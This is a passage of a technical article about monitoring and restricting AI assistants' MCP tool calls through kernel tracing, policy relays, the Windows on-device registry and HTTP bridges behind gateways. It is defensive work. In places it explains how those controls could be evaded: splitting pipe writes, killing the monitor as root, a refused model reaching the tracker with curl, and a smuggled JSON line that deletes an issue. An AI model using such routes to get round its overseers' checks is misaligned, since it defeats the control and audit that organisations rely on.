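    "to_comm": "node"
  },
  "type": "request",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_issue",
    "arguments": { "project": "web", "title": "Login page times out" }
  },
  "raw": "{...}"
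}
```

The sender's name is missing its last letter because Linux keeps only 15 characters of a process name. The receiver is again just `node`, so an investigator needs the process listing to learn that process 4172 was the issue-tracker server.

Griggs points out in *The double-edged sword of MCP* that agents have no built-in identifiers and reach resources the same way a normal user does. The kernel record, unlike the vendor's audit log, still shows that the assistant's process sent this particular call. It can also reveal a server that both inventory methods missed, as soon as somebody uses that server.

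A call that the developer refuses never enters the pipe, so it leaves no record here either. The records contain every argument in plain text, including any confidential material the model passed to a tool, so they need protection.

#### Precedent

The technique is older than MCP. *Open Source Tool for Linux IPC Inspection* (Lehmann, 2021) presented IPCDump, a debugging tool from the security company Guardicore. It records communication between processes on one machine over pipes, Unix-domain sockets, TCP, UDP and several other channels, and it identifies the process at each end. Much of its internal bookkeeping tracks short-lived processes. By default it prints only which processes communicated with each other, but it can also print the contents.

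IPCDump doesn't interpret MCP, so users would have to pick the tool calls out of its output. Lehmann released it as an alpha and warned that some of its hooks attach to internal kernel functions, which differ between kernel versions and Linux distributions.

#### Documented limits

- **Platform:** *MCPSpy* requires Linux with kernel 5.15 or later, on x86-64 or ARM64 processors. An early README, preserved on Ecosyste.ms' *MCPSpy* (2025), gave 5.10 and covered only stdio. Later versions also read HTTPS traffic by hooking the encryption library. Laptops with macOS or Windows are out of reach.
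- **Privileges:** It needs root, and its container image has to run in Docker's privileged mode.
- **Message size:** It misses messages larger than 16 KB. An issue with a long error log pasted into its description could easily exceed that.
- **Parsing:** It doesn't reassemble a message that a program writes or reads in several pieces. A program that wanted to stay out of the record could presumably write each line in two halves.
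- **Pairing:** It can confuse channels that share an inode number, the number by which the kernel identifies a file or pipe within one filesystem. The documentation calls this rare in practice.

A larger problem is that matching by inode may fail for Node.js applications, which use Unix-domain sockets instead of pipes. Each socket has its own inode, whereas the two ends of a pipe share one. Before trusting an empty log, an administrator should make a known call from each application and check that it appears.

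Releases from before the July 2026 revision may also not recognise newer methods such as `server/discover`, although `tools/call` has kept its name.

### Why a record doesn't refuse a call

The hooks copy the bytes without blocking their delivery. The tool can record both the sender and the receiver of a message only once the server has read it, and by then the server may already be filing the issue. A program could kill the server whenever `create_issue` appears in the log, but the server might file the issue first. The server also still receives any message that the tool misses because of its size.

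eBPF itself isn't confined to observation. Slides from a talk at the MCP Dev Summit recommend attaching eBPF programs to the hooks of Linux Security Modules, a kernel framework that can deny an operation before it takes effect. Such a program could stop the issue-tracker server from connecting to attacker.example or opening the developer's private keys. The same slides propose linking process numbers to MCP request IDs, so that an auditor can trace the server's file and network activity back to a call. This is presumably less reliable when one process handles several requests at once.

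Denying `create_issue` by name is harder at this level. The security hook for reading and writing a pipe receives the file and the type of access but not the bytes, so a program attached to it could block the whole channel but couldn't tell `create_issue` from a search. A program attached to the hook for network connections couldn't tell them apart either, because both tools contact the same vendor.

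Tampering is a concern even when a tool only records calls. A process with root privileges, or a developer with administrator rights on the laptop, can stop a monitoring program like *MCPSpy*, and the program's hooks normally disappear with it. Records already sent to another machine would survive, but the program would not record later calls. Ekbote (2026), in *We Empowered AI Agents With 'Hands'*, therefore overstates the protection in describing such tools as an audit trail that even a compromised application with root privileges can't alter.

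## Placing a relay between the client and the server

A relay is a program that the client starts in place of the server. The relay then starts the server and passes messages between the two. It can refuse calls to a tool by name, such as `create_issue`, which software that watches the pipe from the kernel can't do. The client and server still exchange lines of JSON over standard input and output, so neither needs new code.

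### Changing the start command

To put a relay in front of the issue-tracker server, somebody edits its entry in the assistant's configuration file. The name `mcp-relay` is invented for this example:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
      "command": "/usr/local/bin/mcp-relay",
      "args": ["--policy", "/etc/mcp-relay/issues.json",
               "--", "node", "/opt/issue-server/index.js"],
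      "env": { "TRACKER_TOKEN": "example-token-123" }
    }
  }
}
```

The two dashes mark the end of the relay's options, and the original command follows them. The assistant creates its usual pipes and runs `mcp-relay`. The relay creates a second set of pipes and runs `node` at the other end. A line from the assistant now reaches the server only if the relay writes it to the second set. In a process listing, the relay appears as the assistant's child and the server as the relay's child.

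The relay inherits `TRACKER_TOKEN` and passes it to the server. If the company has a secret store, the relay can fetch the token from there and place it only in the server's environment. The configuration file then contains no secret, and a developer who restores the original command gets a server that can't sign in to the tracker. This makes bypassing the relay harder but doesn't prevent it, because the relay runs under the developer's account and the developer could probably fetch the token the same way.

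### Reading, checking and forwarding

The relay runs two loops at the same time, one for each direction:

```
server  = start(original_command)       # second set of pipes
waiting = {}                            # request id -> method

for each line from the client:
    msg = parse(line)
    if msg is not exactly one JSON object:
        log(line, "dropped"); continue

    if msg.method == "tools/call":
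        verdict = check_policy(msg.params)   # no answer means "refuse"
        log(msg, verdict)
        if verdict == "refuse":
            if msg has an id:
                send_to_client(error(msg.id, reason))
            continue

    if msg has a method and an id:
        waiting[msg.id] = msg.method
    send_to_server(msg)

for each line from the server:
    msg = parse(line)
    if msg is not exactly one JSON object:
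        write line to stderr; continue
    if msg is a response:
        method = waiting.remove(msg.id)
        if method == "tools/list" and msg has a result:
            keep only permitted tools in msg.result.tools
        log(msg, method)
    send_to_client(msg)

when the client closes its end:
    close the server's stdin; wait; terminate; kill
```

The test for exactly one JSON object matters with older servers because the protocol's March 2025 revision let a client put several messages on one line as a JSON array. The next revision removed this. A relay without the test would find no `method` at the top level of the array and would forward any tool calls inside it unchecked.

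A message without an `id` is a notification, so the relay logs and drops a forbidden one without replying. Both loops write to the client, so they must take turns, or parts of two messages may end up on the same line.

The relay can forward the original bytes or write the parsed message out again. Forwarding the bytes can't damage a message, but JSON parsers handle duplicate keys differently, so if a message had two `name` fields, the relay might check one while the server ran the other. Writing out the parsed message ensures that the server gets what the relay checked, but it can alter unusual values. For example, a relay written in JavaScript may round whole numbers above about nine quadrillion. If its parser can detect duplicate keys, the relay can avoid both problems by rejecting messages that contain them and forwarding the original bytes of the rest.

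### One allowed call and one refused call

Suppose the company lets assistants search the tracker and file issues in the project `web`, but not in `payroll`, and never lets them delete anything. A policy file for this could be quite short:

```json
{
  "default": "refuse",
  "tools": {
    "search_issues": "allow",
    "create_issue": { "allow_if": { "project": ["web"] } }
  }
}
```

The assistant sends request 7, a `create_issue` call for `web`. The relay finds the tool in the policy, checks the project, writes a log entry and forwards the message. It also records that request 7 was a `tools/call`. The server files the issue and replies "Created issue WEB-482". The relay matches the reply to request 7, logs the outcome and the time taken, and passes the reply to the assistant.

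Request 8 is the same call for `payroll`. The relay logs it and answers it without involving the server:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":8,"error":{"code":-32000,
"message":"Policy: assistants may not file issues in payroll"}}
```

The server's pipe stays empty and the tracker has no new issue. The code -32000 comes from a range that JSON-RPC leaves to implementations.

The relay could instead return an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, which is how a tool reports its own failure. Applications usually pass such a result to the model as text, but may treat a JSON-RPC error as a technical fault and give the model less detail. A model that receives the reason for the refusal can explain it to the developer, but it might also try another route, such as contacting the tracker from the shell with `curl`. Either way, the relay logs the refusal, and an investigator can look for what the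 assistant did next.

### Filtering the tool list

The relay also has to apply the same policy to the list of tools. When the server answers `tools/list`, the relay removes `delete_issue` before passing the list on, so the model doesn't waste attempts on a tool it can't use. It keeps `create_issue` because the policy allows that tool for one project.

The relay still has to check calls even when it filters the tool list. The assistant may hold a list from before the policy changed, a planted instruction may name a hidden tool, and an application can send a call without requesting the list at all. A long list can also arrive in several pages, and the relay has to filter each one.

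The `default` line in the policy covers tools that nobody has reviewed. If a server update adds `bulk_create_issues`, a list of permitted names keeps the tool hidden until somebody adds it, while a list of forbidden names would let it through. An update can also keep a tool's name but change its description, which the model reads as guidance. A relay can catch this by storing a hash of each approved description and argument schema and hiding the tool if either changes.

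### Matching responses to requests

A response doesn't name a method, so the relay can recognise a tool list only by remembering which request asked for it.

Older protocol revisions complicate this by letting a server send its own requests to the client, for instance to ask for text from the model. The server numbers these independently, so its request 7 is unrelated to the client's request 7. If the relay tracks requests in both directions, it needs a separate table for each.

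The matched pairs also help explain the duplicate issues that can follow a server crash. The relay's log would contain a `create_issue` request without a reply, the server's exit, and then a second request with the same arguments. An investigator could conclude that the crash probably caused the duplicate, rather than a decision by the assistant.

### When the policy service doesn't answer

The policy check may read a local file or query a central service. If the service doesn't answer within a couple of seconds, the relay should refuse the call. Otherwise, anyone who can interrupt the connection to the service can bypass the policy. If the service is reachable only over the company's VPN and the tracker is on the public internet, a user could bypass the policy by disconnecting the VPN.

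With this strict rule, a developer who is offline on a train loses every local tool, even those that only read files, and may well remove the relay from the configuration. A signed policy file with an expiry date is a reasonable compromise. The relay applies the policy locally, fetches new versions when it can, and refuses calls only after its copy has expired. It can store log entries on the laptop and send them later. The refusal should also state the actual cause, so that nobody looks for a fault in the tracker.

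One slow check shouldn't delay other messages, so the relay should wait for verdicts in the background. If the client cancels a call that is still waiting for its verdict, the relay drops the call.

Calls also stop if the relay itself crashes, because its pipes close and the assistant loses its connection to the server. If a kernel monitor crashes, calls continue but are not recorded.

### Logs, shutdown and common failures

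The relay should pass the server's standard error through to its own, where the client would normally find the server's log. If the relay opens a pipe for that stream and doesn't read it, the pipe eventually fills. The server then blocks the next time it writes a log line, possibly in the middle of a tool call.

To stop a stdio server, a client closes the server's standard input, waits for it to exit, and terminates it if it doesn't. The relay has to repeat these steps with the real server and finish before the client terminates the relay. If the client waits five seconds before terminating the relay, but the relay waits ten before terminating the server, the relay stops first and the server may keep running.

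If the server exits first, the relay should exit too, so that the client notices and can restart both. A relay that quietly restarts the server hides crashes. It also breaks older servers, which would wait for a new handshake after the client had already completed one.

Most of these faults look like a broken tool server to the developer:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Parse errors or a disconnection right after the start | The relay or the server printed a banner or warning to standard output | Send such text to standard error |
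| One call hangs and the others work | The server printed text without a newline, and its next reply landed on the same line | Log the rejected line in full and fix the server |
| Every call hangs | The relay's output is waiting in a buffer, because many programming languages delay output to a pipe | Flush after every line |
| A tool freezes after days of normal use | The pipe for standard error is full | Read that stream continuously |
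| Server processes remain after the assistant has closed | Something killed the relay before it could stop the server, and the server ignored the end of its input | On Linux, set a signal for the server to receive when the relay dies; on Windows, use a job object that closes with the relay |

Package runners such as `npx` make leftover processes more likely, because killing the runner may not kill the server it started. A leftover stdio server can't receive new calls from the assistant, but it still has its token and may hold files open.

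### Relays that already exist

The debugging tool *mcpsnoop* (2026) only logs messages. A developer puts `mcpsnoop --` before the server's command, as in the configuration above, and the program forwards every byte unchanged. It also sends a copy of each message to a terminal viewer and writes a log for each session to disk. The viewer pairs requests with responses, marks unanswered calls, and displays the server's error output. Version 0.1.0 came out in June 2026, a month before the protocol's current revision, and newer versions have followed.

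*mcpsnoop* can also replay a recorded call against a fresh copy of the server. Replaying calls to tools that write data needs care, because the new copy presumably uses the same tracker, so replaying `create_issue` would file another real issue.

The documentation for *mcpsnoop* mentions a similar logger, mcp-trace. It also explains that MCP Inspector, the protocol's official debugging tool, doesn't do the same job because it connects to a server as a separate client and so doesn't receive the traffic between the assistant and its server.

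In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits released mcp-context-protector, a blocking relay. It stores the tool descriptions that a user has approved and withholds the tools if the server later changes those descriptions. It can also scan tool results for injected instructions and hold back suspicious results until the user reviews them. These controls protect the user against a hostile server. To restrict which projects an assistant may write to, a company needs a policy like the one above, and it may have to write that policy itself.

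### Windows as the launcher

An operating system can also act as the relay. Preview versions of Windows 11 include an on-device registry (ODR), a list of tool servers that AI applications can look up. It is separate from the Windows Registry, the database of system settings. Microsoft says in *Ignite 2025* (2025), its announcement of the public preview, that all communication between agents and the registered servers passes through an "MCP proxy". The proxy verifies the client, enforces permissions and logs every interaction.

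This proxy is a program on the same machine. Origin's *ODR* (2026), an independent analysis based on reverse engineering, reproduces the registry's entry for the File Explorer server that comes with Windows. The entry lists `shellhost.exe` as the server's own program and `stdio` as the transport, but the start command is `odr.exe`, followed by `mcp --proxy` and an identifier for the server's package. An application that chooses this server starts `odr.exe`, which starts the real server and passes messages between the server and the application. A network gateway therefore sees no more of these calls than if the application had started the server directly.

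Origin also registered a test server and found that Windows had rewritten its start command in the same way. With an ordinary relay, a person has to make that edit for each server.

#### Registration

According to Microsoft, developers can register a server in several ways. An app in Microsoft's MSIX package format has an identity that Windows can verify, and Windows registers its server when somebody installs the app. The installer for an unpackaged app can add an MCP bundle, an archive containing a server and its manifest. People can also use Microsoft's command-line tool, running `odr.exe mcp add` with the path of a manifest or the address of a remote server.

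To get the full protection of the contained session described below, a registered server must be an `.exe` file with a package identity, and its manifest must include a fixed copy of its tool list (Microsoft). The issue-tracker server in the example is a script that runs under `node`, so its maker or the company would first have to turn it into an `.exe` file and package it. Many servers that developers start with `npx` or `uvx` would presumably need the same changes.

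#### Consent and logging

Before `odr.exe` starts a server, it identifies the program that started `odr.exe`. Origin found that it collects the process ID, parent process, signing certificate and product name, and that it rejects a few programs, including PowerShell and the Windows command prompt. These details are better evidence of identity than the unverified `clientInfo` field in an MCP message.

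A Windows service then checks whether this user has allowed this client to use this server. If there is no stored permission, Windows asks the user. Windows stores the answers in a database that only the system account can open, so a coding assistant running as the developer can't add a permission for itself.

The permission covers a client and a server, not individual tools. The administrator controls in Microsoft's announcement are similarly broad, switching local or remote servers on and off for a device and setting a minimum security level. Neither kind of control would allow `create_issue` for `web` and refuse it for `payroll`, so that rule would still need a relay or a check inside the server.

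Administrators can read logged events for server invocations, errors and registry changes (Microsoft). Origin traced the consent event, which records the client, the server and the outcome, and counted roughly two dozen other events, including one for tool calls. Its analysis doesn't describe what the tool-call event contains, so it is unclear whether that event would include a new issue's project and title.

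#### The contained session

By default, Windows runs registered servers in a separate session under a separate user account. A server there can't directly reach the developer's files, settings, credentials or open windows, but it can use the internet and run programs within its own session (Microsoft). An ordinary relay checks the messages that go to the server but doesn't isolate it, so the server still runs with all the developer's rights.

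If a server needs the developer's files, its package must declare which standard folders it wants, such as Documents. Windows then asks the developer whether to allow access once, always or not at all, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access*.

Microsoft grants this permission to the host application (the AI application that uses the servers), not to the server that asked for it. Suppose the coding assistant uses a notes server and a packaged version of the issue-tracker server. The notes server asks for access to the Documents folder, and the developer agrees because a notes server plausibly needs it. The issue-tracker server, which has internet access, can now read Documents too. A compromised server could therefore gain access to a folder when the developer approves another server's request.

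With this permission alone, an administrator can't keep confidential files away from a particular server. Using a separate host application for that server would help, since the permission doesn't carry over to another host.

#### Running with reduced protections

Servers outside an MSIX package, including MCP bundles, can't run in the contained session. Applications also can't get them from the registry unless someone turns on the setting "Reduce protections for agent connectors" (Microsoft). "Agent connector" is Microsoft's name for a registered tool server. With the setting on, these servers run with more access and privileges, and Microsoft says the option is intended for testing.

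Origin found a bypass mode in the code that seems to match this setting. It is off by default. When on, it skips all later checks, but only for servers without an MSIX registration. If the mode and the setting are the same, turning it on removes both the consent question and the containment for those servers.

A company that wants to use the registry for its existing scripts must therefore either repackage each script or turn on a setting that removes much of the reason for using the registry.

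#### Release status

Microsoft's latest available documentation of the registry carries a prerelease notice, and Microsoft does not seem to have announced a general release by early October 2026. It released the registry to two test channels in December 2025, together with built-in servers for File Explorer and Windows Settings (*Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7344*, 2025). In March 2026, a Microsoft forum moderator replied to Arrieta Dominguez's *Why on demand agentic registry is unable* (2026) that `odr.exe` was available only in test builds of Windows.

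Microsoft has meanwhile released a different control, Execution Containers, more widely. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced them in June as an early preview. They limit the files and network destinations that an agent can reach, and administrators can require them through the company's device-management service. They became generally available on Windows 11 in October, according to JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026). The June announcement doesn't mention the registry, so it is unclear how the two will fit together.

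### Who can change the launcher

An administrator can install the relay program and its policy file in a folder that the developer can't write to. The configuration line that names the relay is harder to protect, because the assistant normally reads it from the developer's home directory or a project. A developer can replace `mcp-relay` with `node` in a few seconds. Some applications accept a configuration that only an administrator can change, but this protects only those applications.

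With the registry, Windows writes the start command, so the developer has no such line to edit. Only an administrator can turn the whole feature on or off, according to the guide *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*. This protects the launcher better, but only against people without administrator rights. Origin found that `odr.exe` skips most of its checks when the system account calls it, and an administrator can usually run programs under that account.

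The registry also doesn't prevent an assistant from launching a server directly. Origin points out that servers don't have to be in the registry. A developer can still add an ordinary entry to the assistant's own configuration file. Microsoft's statement about "all communication" covers only servers that an application starts through the registry.

| | Relay in a configuration file | Windows' on-device registry |
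|---|---|---|
| Who can change the start command | Usually the developer | Windows sets it at registration |
| How to go around it | Restore the original command | Add an ordinary configuration entry |
| What a rule can refer to | Tool name and arguments | Client and server |
| Limits on the server itself | None | Separate account and session, with internet access |
| Servers it works with | Any stdio server | Packaged `.exe` servers, or others with reduced protections |
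| Availability | Any operating system | Preview versions of Windows 11 |

For most organisations, the relay is currently the practical choice. It works with the servers developers already have, and it can enforce the rule about `payroll`. The registry's advantages are the separate account and a start command that the developer doesn't control, which matter most for servers the organisation doesn't trust. A company that packages its own Windows software could reasonably test the registry now, but shouldn't rely on preview builds for its developers' daily work. Organisations that mainly need isolation can already run servers in containers.

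The two can also work together, because `odr.exe` accepts the same lines of JSON as any stdio server. A configuration entry can start a relay that runs `odr.exe mcp --proxy` followed by the server's package name. The relay checks tools and arguments, while Windows contains the server.

This arrangement needs testing first. `odr.exe` identifies its client from the processes that started it, so it may record the relay as the client instead of the coding assistant. If several assistants used the same relay, Windows might then treat them as a single host, and a file permission the developer granted for one assistant would apply to all the assistants' servers.

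## Converting a stdio server to an HTTP service behind a gateway

A relay checks calls on the developer's laptop, where the developer can usually remove it. A bridge instead runs the stdio server and offers it to clients over HTTP, without changing the server's code. The server then has a network address, so calls to it can go through a gateway.

Once the bridge runs behind the company's gateway, the entry in the assistant's configuration file contains an address instead of a command:

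```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": { "url": "https://gateway.example.com/issues/mcp" }
  }
}
```

The assistant sends its calls to the gateway, the gateway forwards the permitted ones to the bridge, and the bridge writes them to the server's pipe. `TRACKER_TOKEN` has moved from this file to the machine that runs the bridge.

### From an HTTP request to the pipe and back

Suppose the assistant on Dana's laptop calls `create_issue` as request 7. The bridge then does the following:

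1. It accepts the POST request, or refuses it if the `Origin` header names an unexpected website.
2. It authenticates the caller, usually by a key or token in the `Authorization` header. If the gateway has already authenticated Dana, the bridge only has to verify that the request came from the gateway, which can pass Dana's user name in a header.
3. It parses the body and compares it with the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers.
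4. It finds a running server process for this caller, or starts one with the configured command and environment.
5. It replaces the number 7 with a number of its own and writes the message to the process's standard input as a single line.
6. It reads the process's standard output until a reply with its own number arrives, and puts the 7 back.
7. It returns the reply as the HTTP response.

The Model Context Protocol requires the bridge to reject a request with status 400 if its headers and body differ. A gateway that reads only headers relies on this check, and the stdio server can't perform it because it never receives any headers.

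Clients from before July 2026 don't send these headers. The specification advises gateways that enforce policy on the headers to reject requests from such clients. A company that still has older clients therefore needs a gateway that reads the body.

The bridge also has to rewrite the message instead of copying its bytes. JSON allows line breaks between its parts, but on the pipe a line break ends the message. Somebody could send this body, in which the second line is a complete message of its own (metadata left out):

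```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"search_issues","arguments":{"query":
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":8,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"delete_issue","arguments":{"key":"WEB-482"}}}
}}}
```

The gateway parses the message as one search with an odd argument. If the bridge copies the bytes unchanged, the server reads three separate lines. The first and third cause parse errors, which many servers would just log. The second deletes an issue. The bridge can prevent this by rewriting the parsed message on one line.

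#### Streams and broken connections

Some tools send progress messages before their result. The bridge can return these in a stream of Server-Sent Events (SSE), a format that carries several messages in one long HTTP response. A web proxy in between may delay the events by buffering them, so the specification recommends adding the header `X-Accel-Buffering: no` to such responses.

Under the July 2026 revision, a client cancels a streamed request by closing the response stream. A stdio server has no access to that stream, so the bridge must write a `notifications/cancelled` message to the pipe, using the ID it assigned to the request when forwarding it.

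A laptop going to sleep also breaks the stream, which looks like a cancellation to the bridge. The server may have filed the issue by then. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, the revision no longer lets a client resume a broken stream, so a client that still needs the result must send the call again as a new request. Dana could then end up with two identical issues, as can happen after a server crash.

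### Two clients with the same request number

Request numbers only have to be unique within one client. The protocol's official TypeScript library counts up from 0 in every client, so if Dana and a colleague, Lee, share a server process, they will often use the same numbers. The bridge keeps them apart like this:

| Message | Number at the client | Number on the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's `create_issue` goes to the server | 7 | 101 |
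| Lee's `search_issues` goes to the server | 7 | 102 |
| The search result returns to Lee | 7 | 102 |
| "Created issue WEB-482" returns to Dana | 7 | 101 |

The bridge stores each open request's HTTP connection and original ID under the new ID, so replies can arrive in any order. JSON-RPC IDs can be numbers or strings, and the bridge must restore the original type. A client that sent the number `7` may not recognise the string `"7"`.

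Other fields need the same treatment. A progress message carries a token that the client chose, and some libraries reuse the request number as the token. In older revisions, a cancellation from an HTTP client identifies the request by the client's own number. If the bridge forwarded Lee's cancellation of request 7 unchanged, the server would find no such request or might stop someone else's.

GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a security advisory for the TypeScript library, describes a flaw that occurs when request numbers collide. The library stored the HTTP connection for each request number. If a developer used one transport object for several clients, Lee's request 7 overwrote the entry for Dana's request 7, and the reply to Dana's call could go to Lee. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity (7.1 out of 10) and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected.

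Version 1.26.0 fixes the leak by raising an error when code reuses these objects unsafely, so developers must create new ones for each request or session. This separates the clients only on the HTTP side. A bridge that feeds several clients into one child process still has to renumber the requests on the pipe.

According to the advisory, setups with a single client were not affected, so a test with one assistant would miss the fault. A company should test any bridge with at least two clients that send slow and fast calls at the same time.

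### One shared process or one for each user

Renumbering lets clients share a process, but a stdio server was written for one client and gets its credentials when it starts. Later messages contain no instruction to use a different person's token.

Suppose a company has 40 users and 6 servers, and every user has two sessions open with every server. Each server process needs 100 MB of memory. Each user makes 60 calls an hour, and a process started for a single call runs for three seconds.

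| Mapping | Processes | Memory | What users share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process per server | 6 | 0.6 GB | Process, its state and its token |
| One per user and server | 40 × 6 = 240 | 24 GB | Nothing, if each has a personal token |
| One per session | 240 × 2 = 480 | 48 GB | The token, unless the bridge inserts personal ones |
| One per call | About 2 on average, with 2,400 starts an hour | About 0.2 GB on average | As for sessions |

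Without a bridge, the 40 laptops already run at least 240 of these processes, six on each, so the total isn't alarming. But the bridge requires one machine to run them all.

With six shared processes, all 40 users act through the same six credentials. The tracker's audit log attributes every issue to one account, and a user whose own account has no access to the `payroll` project can read it if the shared token has access. The gateway can still restrict each call and record who made it, but the tracker no longer enforces each user's permissions.

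A simple bridge starts each process with the same environment, so 480 separate processes could all hold the same tracker token. To use personal tokens, the bridge must identify the user and insert their token when it starts the process. PyPI's *mcp-stdio* describes a bridge that can isolate its server processes by user, but only if OAuth, a standard sign-in protocol, is turned on.

Sharing a server also affects speed and state. If a server handles one call at a time and ten two-second searches arrive together, the last user waits 20 seconds. In a shared browser server, Lee could navigate away from a page that Dana's assistant is about to click on.

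It is usually best to share some servers and run the others per user. Suppose three of the six servers, such as a calculator or a search over public documentation, need no credentials and keep no data between calls. The company can share those three and run the other three separately for each of the 40 users, which takes 3 + 3 × 40 = 123 processes and 12.3 GB.

### What changes in translation

On a pipe, the server can write a line whenever it likes. Over HTTP, the bridge can deliver a message only if the client has a response stream open for it. How much gets lost depends on the protocol revision:

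| Event | HTTP before July 2026 | HTTP since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply or progress message | Response to the client's POST | The same |
| Question to the user during a call | Separate request from the server, usually within a session | Part of the reply; the client repeats the call with the answer |
| Notice that the tool list has changed | Stream that the client opens with GET | Stream that the client opens with `subscriptions/listen` |
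| Cancellation | Separate message | Closed response stream |
| Text on standard error | Outside the protocol | Outside the protocol |

A bridge that starts a new process for each call, or keeps no sessions, may drop notices that the server sends outside a call. If it drops a notice that the tool list has changed, the client keeps using the old list. Since July 2026, tool lists have carried a time limit for reuse, which reduces this problem. After the conversion, the server's error output goes to the bridge's machine, so developers who used to debug from the client's log need access to it there.

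#### Sessions

Google explains that the session IDs in the older revisions tied each client to the container that held its session in memory. Bridges had the same restriction. Apache APISIX's *Host MCP Servers via HTTP SSE with APISIX* describes a prototype bridge inside an API gateway whose copies didn't share sessions, so a load balancer had to send each client to the same copy every time.

According to the Model Context Protocol's release-candidate announcement (2026), removing session IDs lets a server that needed session-based routing run behind a load balancer that sends requests to each copy of the server in turn.

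A bridge gets only part of that benefit because its child processes can still hold state. Under the new revision, a browser server can give the model a handle for an open page, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument, but the page itself stays in one process's memory. If the next call goes to another copy of the bridge or to a fresh process, the handle refers to nothing. In a shared process, the handle works, but anyone who learns it may be able to use it unless the server checks who owns it.

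The revision makes questions to the user easier to route. An older server sends each question as a separate request, and in a shared process nothing in that request reliably identifies the user it's for. Under the revision, the server includes the question in its reply to a numbered call, so the bridge can use that number to find the right client. The bridge still can't give the server that client's credentials.

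#### Older servers behind newer bridges

An older stdio server expects a handshake, and whatever the client and server agree on during it applies until the process exits. For such a server, the bridge should either keep one process for each session or perform the handshake itself each time it starts a process.

The Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) page lists which clients and servers work together. A client that supports both old and new revisions can use either kind of server. A client that supports only the new revision fails with an old server, and an old client fails with a server that supports only the new revision. A bridge that forwards messages without translating them doesn't fix this mismatch. The open-source bridge *Supergateway*, for example, supports the 2026-07-28 revision only when the client and the stdio server share a protocol version.

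A bridge can send `server/discover` to find out which kind of server it has started, but this can make some older servers exit. The Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* page, part of the TypeScript library's documentation, warns that servers built with the official Rust library do so if any request arrives before the handshake. The TypeScript library therefore sends the probe to a second, disposable process. Other old servers don't answer, and the client waits for the full timeout. A bridge that starts a process for each call should store the result, or every call to a server that doesn't answer the probe will begin with that wait.

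### Where to run the server

A stdio-to-HTTP bridge works much the same way wherever it runs, but its location determines which files the server can open, where the server's token is stored and whether calls pass through the company's gateway.

#### A bridge on the user's machine

*Supergateway* runs a stdio server with a single command. By default it offers the server over the deprecated SSE transport, so the command has to ask for Streamable HTTP:

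```
supergateway --stdio "node /opt/issue-server/index.js" \
  --outputTransport streamableHttp --host 127.0.0.1 --port 8000
```

Each SSE or WebSocket connection gets its own server process. For Streamable HTTP, a stateful mode preserves the sessions that older clients use. If a tool under the new revision needs an answer from the user, the bridge keeps the unfinished operation for up to five minutes of inactivity. It keeps at most 64 unfinished operations at a time.

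Nearly any stdio server works this way because its files and token stay on the laptop. The bridge can hide and refuse tools by name, as a relay does, but the arrangement does little for central control because a call to `127.0.0.1:8000` never reaches the company's gateway.

For traffic to pass through the gateway, the assistant has to call the gateway, and the gateway has to call back to the laptop. That requires an open port on a machine that changes networks, sleeps and is usually behind a firewall. Running a gateway program on the laptop avoids the round trip, but as with a relay, the developer can often stop or bypass it.

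The name mcp-proxy also appears on many machines. At least two unrelated open-source bridges use it, one in Python and one in TypeScript, so an inventory should record the package's source as well as its name.

#### A gateway that starts the server

Some gateways have a built-in bridge. The open-source agentgateway reads the stdio server's command and arguments from its own configuration file, according to Agent Gateway's *stdio Transport*. It can then add sign-in, metrics and permissions for individual tools.

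The same page contrasts "one client per server" under direct stdio with "multiple clients share servers" under the gateway. Sharing could mean that clients use the same process or just the same configuration entry. An administrator can find out which by connecting two clients, calling a tool from each, and listing the gateway's child processes.

TrueFoundry, a commercial gateway, runs stdio servers in a sandbox. TrueFoundry's *What is Hosted Stdio-based MCP Server?* explains that an administrator can paste in an entry from an assistant's configuration file and mark each environment variable as global or per-user. Per-user is the better choice for `TRACKER_TOKEN` because the gateway then fills in the caller's own token, so the tracker can apply Dana's permissions to Dana's calls.

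TrueFoundry runs stdio servers through an mcp-proxy library in stateless mode. Notices sent outside a call's response stream don't reach the client. If a package fails to install, no error appears and the server stays in the "starting" state indefinitely. TrueFoundry recommends the feature only for local development in code editors, so a company should ask TrueFoundry about this limit before using the feature for unattended agents.

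With either product, the files and credentials that a server needs must be on the gateway's side. According to TrueFoundry's documentation, its example file server works on files inside the sandbox, so Dana's assistant could call `read_file` successfully and still not find Dana's project. Some gateways also start stdio servers only in containers, according to the documentation for GitHub's gateway on pkg.go.dev.

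#### Which servers have to stay on the laptop

A server can move if it would give the same answers on another machine with the same environment variables. The issue-tracker server can move because it needs only its code, a token and a connection to the tracker.

These kinds of server usually fail it:

- Servers that read or edit the developer's working files. A copy of the repository on the gateway lacks changes that Dana hasn't committed yet.
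- Servers that control something on the laptop, such as the open browser, the code editor, a phone simulator or a desktop application.
- Servers that use a credential bound to the machine, such as a hardware key or an entry in the operating system's password store.
- Servers that reach a database or test service that listens only on the laptop.

A server may have some tools that can run centrally and others that can't. A Git server's history search could run centrally on a copy of the repository, but its commit tool needs Dana's working directory. The company could split such a server in two and move only the part with the history search.

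#### An outbound tunnel from a private machine

A tunnel lets a server stay on the laptop while its calls pass through a remote gateway. A program on the laptop opens a connection to the gateway and keeps it open. The gateway sends tool calls back through that connection, so the laptop needs no open port.

ContextForge, IBM's open-source gateway, includes such a program. According to IBM's *MCP Reverse Proxy*, the program starts the stdio server locally and carries all its messages over the connection. The server then appears automatically in the gateway's catalogue, and an administrator can list the connected machines and disconnect any of them.

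If Dana's file server automatically appears in the catalogue like any other, a colleague with access to it could read files on Dana's laptop. The gateway's permissions should limit each tunnelled server to its owner from the start.

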